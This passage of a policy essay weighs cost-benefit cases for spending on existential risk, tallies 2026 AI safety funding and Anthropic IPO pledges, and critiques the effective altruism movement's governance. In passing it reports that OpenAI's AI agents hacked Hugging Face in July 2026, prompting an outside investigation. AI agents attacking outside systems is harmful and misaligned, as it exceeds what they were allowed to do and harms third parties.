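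The full model allows effectiveness to change as spending grows. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs.

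The best amount was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. From the baseline, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending a year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk instead of half.

Even the baseline figure looks too high on Jones's own inputs. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that risk, so the benefit would be worth only about 30% of a year's GDP, even if the payments were spread over ten years. The model seems to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. If all ten years count as a cost, the best level of spending in the baseline case falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero, and the 1.8% in the simpler example falls to 0.18%, or about $50 billion a year.

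Heavy spending would still make sense if AI is more dangerous than the baseline assumes. With a risk of 5% and the other inputs unchanged, the corrected answer is about 8% of GDP a year. That risk is in line with a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. For a risk of 1%, that holds only if spending reduces the risk considerably more effectively than the baseline assumes.

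### Paying for certainty

Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrive at much larger sums in *The Economics of p(doom)* by asking a different question. ("p(doom)" is a nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.) They imagine a world in which advanced AI has taken over the most important decisions. If its goals match human interests and stay that way, the economy might grow by 30% a year indefinitely. They calculate what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee that outcome.

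Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has the wrong goals and humanity dies out at once, and a further 1% chance that its goals go wrong later and cause extinction after fifty years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove both risks. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up about 25%. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5%.

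These figures are upper limits, because Growiec and Prettner assume the payment would remove the danger completely. In Jones's terms, they calculate how much safety is worth but not how well money produces it. They also value an endless and extraordinarily rich future, so their result doesn't rest on the lives of people alive today the way Shulman and Thornley's does.

Growiec and Prettner say that their planner would pay at least 10% even on the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. That figure is a misleading guide to spending today, because the two 1% risks apply only after AI has taken over. Their illustration of LeCun's view assumes a 50% chance that such AI arrives and then a 1% chance that it takes over, so a takeover is only 0.5% likely. Someone who believed this would have little reason to give up a tenth of their consumption now.

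The answer also depends on how cautious the planner is. Growiec and Prettner assumed a fairly low aversion to risk for the 10% figure, so as not to exaggerate. At the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would pay almost everything to avoid extinction, and would prefer not to develop this kind of AI unless the risk of immediate extinction was below 0.28%. For such a planner, holding back the technology may be better than any safety budget. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that economists know little about how to combine individual attitudes to risk into a single attitude for humanity, and they ask readers to treat the results with caution.

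### How much would the money achieve?

None of these researchers measured the effect of spending. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 points with a thought experiment and say that a full defence would need more space than they had. Jones writes only that the effectiveness figure "seems plausible". Growiec and Prettner assume complete success.

The assumptions also differ widely. In Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce the combined risk by at least 0.1 points, twenty times as much, and their preferred estimate is a hundred times Jones's figure. Some of this gap arises because their programme covers three dangers and they chose cheap measures for it, while Jones needed a curve that also made sense for spending trillions. Still, if Jones's rate were right, their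 $400 billion programme would produce only about $32 billion in benefits on the cautious assumptions.

The risk estimates are just as uncertain. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that he meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad, who used to work at the Global Priorities Institute, thinks Ord's total of 1 in 6 is too high by a couple of orders of magnitude. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *#18 David Thorstad* (2025), he argued that species like ours are very hard to wipe out. He could name only one mammal that a pandemic had driven to extinction, a rat on a single island, whereas humans are spread across the world and can make vaccines.

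Thorstad also described a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". When researchers looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, they found little risk of extinction. The largest estimates are now for engineered pandemics and AI, where there is the least evidence to check them against. Thorstad accepts that if separate evidence shows the total risk is large, it must come from the dangers that nobody has been able to rule out. Without that evidence, he thinks each danger that turns out to be small should make us less worried about the rest.

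Pierson and Gibert pointed out that forecasters with good track records put the risk this century at about 1 in 100, and specialists at about 1 in 20. Thorstad was unimpressed because the individual answers vary so widely. When the true probability is tiny, a few high guesses can pull up the average. The forecasters had also earned their track records on questions about the next year or two, which is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a century ahead.

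If all three of Ord's figures were a hundred times too high, the risk over the next decade would be about 0.018%. Removing all of it would be worth between about $116 billion and $290 billion to Americans, depending on the value of a life and the discount rate. A $400 billion programme would then fail the cost-benefit test, even if it eliminated the risk.

But Thorstad's doubts are mainly about extinction, whereas Shulman and Thornley count disasters that kill 5 billion people. Ord's 5% for nuclear war was not an estimate of extinction, so showing that some people would survive is not a reason to lower it. If that figure stands and the other two fall a hundredfold, the risk over the decade is still about 0.5%. Most of the money should then go to preventing nuclear war, but Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about which measures would help.

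They mainly reply that the estimates don't have to be exact, because a risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify the spending. They think it would be reckless to put the chance of nuclear war this century below 1%, given the number of false alarms and near misses since 1945. For pandemics, they can use the frequency of outbreaks like Covid-19. They have no similar record for AI, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. But the AI part of their programme is so cheap that it would be worth funding even if the estimates were far too high. A 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe would be enough to justify the $10 billion.

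Some of Thorstad's better-known arguments don't affect these calculations. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the longtermist case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 20% risk every century, it has only about a 0.24% chance of lasting 27 centuries, so surviving this century does little to secure the distant future. This doesn't weaken the case for reducing risk to save people who are alive now. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) doesn't weaken that case either, because it criticises how longtermists estimate the value of the far future.

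### Is the next dollar well spent?

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole and still waste most of its money. Suppose the first $100 billion of the $400 billion removed 0.09 percentage points of risk and the other $300 billion removed only 0.01. The total benefit would still be $646 billion, but the last $300 billion would contribute just $65 billion of it. Shulman and Thornley say governments should fund each measure that passes, which would avoid this kind of waste. But a government would need a separate estimate of each measure's effect, and they give one only for pandemics.

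A measure that passes the test may still not be the best use of the money. Thorstad agrees that pandemic prevention is worthwhile, and credits effective altruists with calling for it before Covid-19. But if the risk of extinction is as low as he believes, spending the same money on malaria prevention might do more good.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if the benefit of preventing each one, considered separately, exceeds the cost. One reason is that paying for large projects makes a society poorer. A country might sensibly give up 10% of its consumption to remove the danger from AI, or 10% to remove the danger from pandemics. But once it has paid for one, it has less left to live on, so giving up another 10% is a bigger sacrifice.

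## Who pays for the work now, and where could more money come from?

Donors who fund AI safety expect to give nearly $2 billion in 2026, about half of it from the fortune of one couple. Jones considers spending 1% of American GDP a year justified in most cases, and the donors' total is less than a hundredth of that, but it is already more than Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. Much more may follow, because Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have promised to give away shares. However, the founders' promises aren't binding, many of the donors have other causes in mind, and some of the groups that might receive the money exist to scrutinise Anthropic.

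### What donors give

The fullest figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a website where donors fund projects in public.

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to rich donors | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring materials, since taken down |
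| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30m | $100m | A plan to give "up to" this much |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund in Britain and Sweden | No figure | $100m | Money it plans to "mobilize" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a new platform for pooling donations | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communications |
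| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $566m | $1.85bn | |

The total more than triples in a year, but some of the 2026 figures are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $650 million, over a third of the total, and none of them has published grants on that scale. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and work on democracy. Astralis does not aim to make $100 million in grants until 2027.

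Some money may appear in the table twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants and is one of the five smaller funders. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who, with Cari Tuna, pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Jaan Tallinn provided the other $34 million and has offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture, but the table lists more funders than there are independent sources of money.

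Donors also commit money faster than they pay it out. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 adds a second fund that covers catastrophic risks more broadly.) Some of the new grants run for more than one year. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that may be untrustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. These two grants add $138 million to the commitments for 2026, but if paid out evenly they come to about $58 million a year.

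The OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grants by late September but paid out only about $200 million. Those sums cover all its programmes, including medical research. By November it hadn't published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", the programme that includes AI safety.

### Governments, companies and other dangers

Manifund's total leaves out the running costs of government institutes. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project offers researchers more than £27 million, though part of that comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies rather than the government. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which makes awards of about $1.5 million each to university researchers.

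Companies disclose little about their own spending. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be winding it down. Nvidia has promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing power over five years to work on the safety and security of AI agents. The companies' own safety teams probably cost much more. Safety staff at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If the leading companies employed 500 such people at $1 million a year each, that would add $500 million a year to the total, excluding spending on computers.

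Biosecurity receives less from the same donors. Coefficient gave $30 million for it in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. There is even less private money for preventing nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private donors in that field, decided in 2021 to leave it. Longview runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund but doesn't publish how much the fund gives.

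Companies spend far more on building AI than the listed donors give to AI safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans in June 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. That is 43 times what the donors expect to give all year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in as much in ten days as the donors give to AI safety in a year.

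### How large is the gap?

In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's results to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world was spending. The post's estimate of world spending in 2024, just over $100 million, was too low, since Coefficient alone committed $168 million that year. Giving has since grown so much that 1% of American GDP, the lower end of the post's range, is now about 170 times what donors expect to give, or a little over two orders of magnitude more.

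Other yardsticks give very different answers.

| Yardstick | Amount a year | Compared with $1.85bn |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's AI measures | Up to $1bn | About half |
| Jones's simple example, counting ten years of costs | $50bn | 27 times |
| Google's planned fundraising for AI | $80bn, once | 43 times |
| 1% of US GDP | $310bn | 170 times |
| Jones's full model with a 5% risk, counting ten years of costs | $2.5tn | 1,300 times |

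The last row depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the risk is 1% instead of 5%, the optimal spending in the same model is zero, so current giving would already be too high. Whether AI safety needs a thousand times more money therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and how well money reduces the danger, and the small size of the field doesn't settle either question.

Shulman and Thornley's figure is low for a different reason. They added up the cost of the research they had in mind and didn't try to find the point where more spending would stop being worthwhile.

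Shulman and Thornley's programme suggests a much larger shortfall in pandemic prevention. Its pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, 200 times what Coefficient had given for biosecurity by September 2026. The true gap is smaller because governments already spend a lot on preparing for pandemics. But a donor who accepted the programme's list of measures would still have more reason to look for gaps in biosecurity than in AI research.

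The comparison with Google is the least useful guide to how much funding AI safety needs. A method for detecting deception in a model might be cheap to develop and still protect everyone. A country doesn't base its fire service's budget on what builders spend. But the comparison does show that the companies could afford far more safety research than donors now fund.

### The Anthropic windfall

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes several ways some of that wealth could reach charities.

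Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

The value of the pledge has changed quickly. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated it at $37.8 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated that by October it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, which cut the value of the pledge by about $32 billion, or 17 years of AI safety giving at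 the 2026 rate.

Anthropic has also put 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund. Those 846.8 million shares were worth about $74 billion at that closing price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set level. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and has no timetable for paying anything out.

Anthropic's employees can pledge shares to charity too, and about half do. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion, which would bring $53 billion in matching gifts at a price of $95 a share. Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

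Some of these gifts are complete. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter to match shares that employees donated in August, and settled it in October with about 28 million shares, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The matching rates were between one-to-one and three-to-one, so employees must have given shares worth roughly $0.7 billion to $2 billion. The match alone is larger than all the AI safety giving in Manifund's table. But many employees give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants later, and American law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

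The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the other big source of new wealth. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that spending a tenth of this each year would mean roughly $40 billion in annual giving (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He compared that to four or five Gates Foundations, but said it would still be less than 10% of American philanthropy.

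### How much would go to existential risk?

Much of the money will go to other causes. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $2 billion in 2026, only a little over half of it for AI safety and biosecurity. In August it announced its largest grant ever, a $276 million gift made jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell to buy malaria nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

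Anthropic's donors have varied plans. Anthropic has suggested that the Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to established charities or pay "specific populations" directly, and gave AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem to address. Boston 25 News reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, expects the company's success to bring more support for disease research. At least one founder will give to a savings programme for American children, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Utah news site KSL. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations.

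A Coefficient grantmaker is more hopeful about funding for AI safety. They wrote in a recruitment post on the EA Forum, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. But the post was meant to attract applicants, and it describes the philanthropists' hopes, which are even less binding than pledges.

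By a rough calculation, the founders' pledges, the Public Benefit Fund, and the employees' gifts with their matches are worth about $248 billion at the offer price. If the donors kept every promise, spent a tenth of the total each year and gave a fifth of that to existential risk, the field would gain about $5 billion a year. That is nearly three times what the listed donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026, and much more than Shulman and Thornley's AI budget.

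But the whole $248 billion, if it all went to AI safety, would fund spending at 1% of American GDP for less than ten months. If Jones is right that spending on that scale is justified every year, most of it would have to come from taxes or from the AI companies' own revenue.

### Can the donors stay independent?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside organisations to analyse the attack. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, and Berger says Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He argues that philanthropists suit this role because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves".

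That argument is weaker if the philanthropists' money comes from the companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, led the latest revision of that policy and is married to Daniela Amodei. He has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to possible reviewers.

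Donors can influence work without giving orders. A reviewer who hopes for a second grant may soften a report, and a group that wants to halt AI development may never be funded at all. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reported the accusation and wrote that groups such as PauseAI were unlikely to receive much of the Anthropic money. Funders turn down groups for many reasons, so a refusal doesn't prove a conflict of interest. Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

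Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. His example shows that AI investors can be willing to fund restrictions on AI and not just friendly critics, though one investor is weak evidence of how several thousand newly rich employees will behave.

The founders will also keep much of their power over Anthropic after giving away most of their wealth. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. That share has no financial value, so the founders can keep it however much they donate. The matching gifts consist of non-voting shares, so the charities that receive them will gain if Anthropic's share price rises but will have almost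 no say in how the company behaves.

Dependence on AI shares would be a problem even if every donor were impartial. If the shares halved in value, so would the pledges. That might do little harm if the shares fell because AI proved less powerful than investors expected, since the danger would probably be smaller too. It would do much more harm if they fell after a serious accident, when outside investigators would be most needed. An investigator could even reduce its own future funding by publishing a report that lowered the share price.

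Charities have lost promised money in this way before. The Future Fund, the giving arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised grants to many effective altruist groups when FTX collapsed in 2022. Some never received the money, and others faced demands to return it. Transformer considers Anthropic donations safer because the company has a real product and revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told the publication that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Gifts already made should therefore be safe, but charities could still lose money that donors have only pledged.

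Several funders have tried to limit these conflicts. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued it at about $500 million that November and quoted Tuna as saying the move should "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple can no longer profit personally from the stake. But Tuna said that any large return would go back into philanthropy, so the money available for their causes still depends partly on Anthropic's success.

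Under a separate rule for its investments in AI and biosecurity companies, Coefficient will by default donate the shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither it nor the couple's foundation keeps a financial interest in companies that Coefficient's policy work might affect. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) warns that the gift will produce no cash for some time. The rule removes this conflict of interest, but it doesn't cover donations from people who got rich at an AI company, which are likely to total much more.

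Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. A watchdog that followed the same rule would be easier to trust, but it would have to turn down most of the new wealth. Manifund's description of the rule also omits outside investors, who can have just as much at stake in an AI company's share price.

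An organisation with several funders may survive if one refuses it money. The research organisation FAR.AI found several in 2025, as it explained in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. They included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI companies' own safety fund. The protection is weaker than it looks, because Moskovitz now gives through two of these funders and AI companies pay for another.

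Donors could also sell their AI shares early and diversify, so that a fall in one company's share price would not cut off funding for the work. Anthropic's founders cannot do this with most of their shares until well into 2027. Until then, a charity that relies on their pledges to hire staff is taking the risk that Anthropic's share price will fall or that the founders will not keep their pledges.

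## Should one small movement lead the work?

The founding movement took some of the largest dangers seriously years before governments did, and it funded research that hardly anyone else would. That record is a good reason to listen to the movement, but a weaker reason to let it keep leading now that legislators, AI companies and many voters have views of their own. The movement also relies on a few donors and a narrow pool of recruits, and the public has no way to replace its leaders.

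### What the movement did first

Alan Turing wrote about machine intelligence in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good speculated in the mid-1960s about machines that would outdo humans. But hardly anyone worked on the danger until the 2000s, when Yudkowsky began warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, as The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts. According to a 2023 news report cited in *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), many technical experts had found such scenarios implausible until a year or so earlier.

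The movement could also wait longer for results than politicians can, because its donors don't face elections. Bliss, a law professor, interviewed 53 people who work on existential risk, many of them lawyers. One said that 99.5% of policymakers don't realistically think humans could go extinct in the next 100 years. Another said that in politics the long term means a year from now. Open Philanthropy, a donor since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The centre opened in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

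Groups funded by the movement can move quickly too. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents on 21 July 2026. On 26 August, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a 91-page independent investigation. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article hostile to the movement in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, gives this timeline. Governments can also react fast, as a member of Congress introduced a bill two days after the disclosure. But the investigation required skills that few people outside the AI companies have.

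It is harder to say what would have happened without the movement, but AI researchers would probably have raised the alarm themselves once they saw how fast their own systems were improving. Physicists did so about nuclear weapons and biologists about gene splicing, without a movement of philosophers. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in October, therefore probably went too far when he said that nobody would take AI risk very seriously today "without those pioneers" (Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)).

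Even so, the movement's head start of ten or fifteen years was worth having. When Congress turned to AI in 2023, it needed people who understood the subject, and the main alternative to the movement's experts was experts from the industry. Governments still haven't caught up. In Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, the policy analyst Vivek Chilukuri says they "often don't know what questions to ask". Chilukuri works for a Washington think tank that has taken grants from Open Philanthropy.

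The movement also helped create the industry. People concerned about AI safety helped found three of the leading AI companies, as Ngo (2024) points out in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and two of the movement's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic. These companies do a lot of safety research, but they also compete to build the technology the movement fears. If their rivalry brought dangerous AI forward by several years, it used up part of the head start. Other companies might have built the same systems a little later, so nobody knows how large this effect was. If the movement gets credit for the research institutes, it is also partly responsible for the race.

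### Do its values represent anyone else's?

The best-known criticism from inside the field is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism of the kind Bostrom used. They acknowledge that this approach helped to establish the field, but object that few people accept any one of these views and far fewer accept all three.

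Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were male, but that survey is a poor guide to who studies extinction today. Still, they are surely right that the combination is rare.

Cremer and Kemp say it is risky for a whole field to rely on an unpopular view, even one that may be true, because values shape what researchers count as a disaster. Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Most people would see an enormous difference between the two. A researcher who didn't might accept great dangers to keep technology advancing.

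One reply is that people don't need unusual values to oppose extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In another poll, nearly 80% wanted to slow or stop AI development, though AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case counted only people's concern for their own safety. Most of the advocates Bliss studied were uncertain or sceptical about strong longtermism, so Cremer and Kemp's description fits the field's famous books better than the people who work in it.

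The reply works when the question is whether to prevent extinction, but not when people disagree about what to give up for it. They may disagree about how long the world should wait for new medicines if a pause in AI development delays them, or how much surveillance of laboratories is acceptable. Someone who thinks nearly all value lies in the distant future will answer these questions differently from most voters. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of how it might happen, and they want democratic deliberation to have more say in policy. One reader objected that they had ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The objection is fair, but the movement can't consult future generations either.

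### Insiders and outsiders

About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better* anonymously in 2023. They say research on collective intelligence shows that a group's judgement depends more on its diversity and on whether members feel able to speak up than on how rational each member is. They consider the movement badly organised by that standard. A 2020 survey of effective altruists that Bliss cites found that 70.5% were male and 75.9% were white, with a median age of 27. *Doing EA Better* adds that employers and funders often prefer inexperienced people who share the movement's outlook to outside experts who don't.

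The anonymous critics also distinguish shallow criticism, such as arguing that a programme deserves a rating 12% higher, from deep criticism, which questions the movement's basic methods, leading figures or donors. They say the movement thanks people for shallow criticism, while those who offer deep criticism may worry about ever getting another grant.

Cremer described this worry in a forum post about the paper, also called *Democratising Risk* (2021). The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can with Ord, replied that he would be excited to fund critical work, and several grantmakers said the paper wouldn't count against Cremer or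 Kemp. Other readers thought the paper tried to cover too much and argued some points badly, which could explain part of the hostility.

These assurances were probably sincere, but they don't solve the problem. Rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason, and researchers who fear a funder will censor themselves even if the fear is mistaken.

Bliss found a healthier culture in a study centred on the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation that students and a visiting professor founded at Harvard in 2020. The study describes a norm of "supportive dissent" there. The two accounts are compatible, because the lawyers Bliss studied argued about strategy but shared a method for choosing causes, so much of their dissent was probably of the shallow kind. The sources are also biased in opposite directions, since unhappy people write anonymous complaints, while an organisation that lets a researcher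 sit in on its meetings is likely to be fairly confident.

### The FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had pledged much of a fortune once valued at $29 billion to reducing existential risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The movement lost a lot of money and, for some years, much of its reputation.

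*Doing EA Better* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who noted that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, and therefore doubted that such people could foresee far more complex and distant disasters. The comparison is partly unfair, because fraudsters hide what they are doing and FTX's professional investors missed the fraud too. Failing to spot a fraud is weak evidence of how well someone can judge how a virus might spread.

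More damaging evidence comes from 2022, when the movement held a contest for criticism of its own ideas. One entry warned about conflicts of interest and the dangers of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the entry won nothing. A related comment gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and readers voted it down so heavily that its author eventually deleted it. As *Doing EA Better* describes them, neither warning predicted the fraud. But both were deep criticisms, and the movement received them as badly as its anonymous critics would have expected.

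In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer concluded that institutions, rather than well-intentioned individuals, have to keep excessive risk-taking in check. A university or a charity with strict rules can also take money from a crook, but an organisation with hundreds of donors can lose one and carry on.

The field survived the collapse of FTX mainly because it had another very large donor, Open Philanthropy. The failure of Open Philanthropy would have been much harder to survive, and the field's dependence on it has eased only a little.

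### Who decides within the movement?

Nobody had the job of deciding whether the movement should embrace Bankman-Fried. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), MacAskill explains how such gaps in responsibility arise. He isn't neutral, because he reportedly put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, but he knows the organisations well.

In some ways MacAskill finds the movement quite centralised. Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the money for building the movement, and any movement-building project with a budget of $1 million a year or more probably needed its support. Two linked charities, both called Effective Ventures, housed most of that work. MacAskill names 17 senior figures, including himself, who had all held posts at Open Philanthropy or senior posts at Effective Ventures. About 30 leading people usually met once a year.

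In other ways the movement is very loose. It has no chief executive and no membership test, and anyone can put "effective altruism" in the name of a project. MacAskill calls it a "do-ocracy", in which things happen because somebody decides to do them. When something goes wrong, often nobody was formally responsible for it, or for making sure that someone else was.

He concludes that the movement has the "worst of both worlds". Outsiders treat it as a single body, so one group's scandal damages all the others. But it lacks the tight coordination and clear lines of authority that would let a real organisation prevent or respond to a scandal. Members make this worse by assuming that someone at the centre must have noticed a problem and must be working on it.

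"Worst" may be an exaggeration. People in a loose network can start projects without waiting for permission and still get useful advice from one another, which helped the movement act quickly. In 2023 MacAskill leaned towards more decentralisation, partly because he doubted that anyone could centralise the movement further, and he wanted it to become more like an academic field. But an academic field has many employers and sources of money, as well as no leader. If one funder can decide which large projects go ahead, the freedom to start projects mainly helps people with cheap ones.

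The arrangement also has a drawback for outsiders, because nobody can commit the movement to a deal with a government or hear complaints from citizens who object to its influence.

### Influence and resistance in Washington

Ngo argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its own power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and tries to stop the release of some research and models. Outsiders can't check motives, so they judge the community by its effect on the balance of power and push back. Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and he acknowledges that the big AI companies seek power too.

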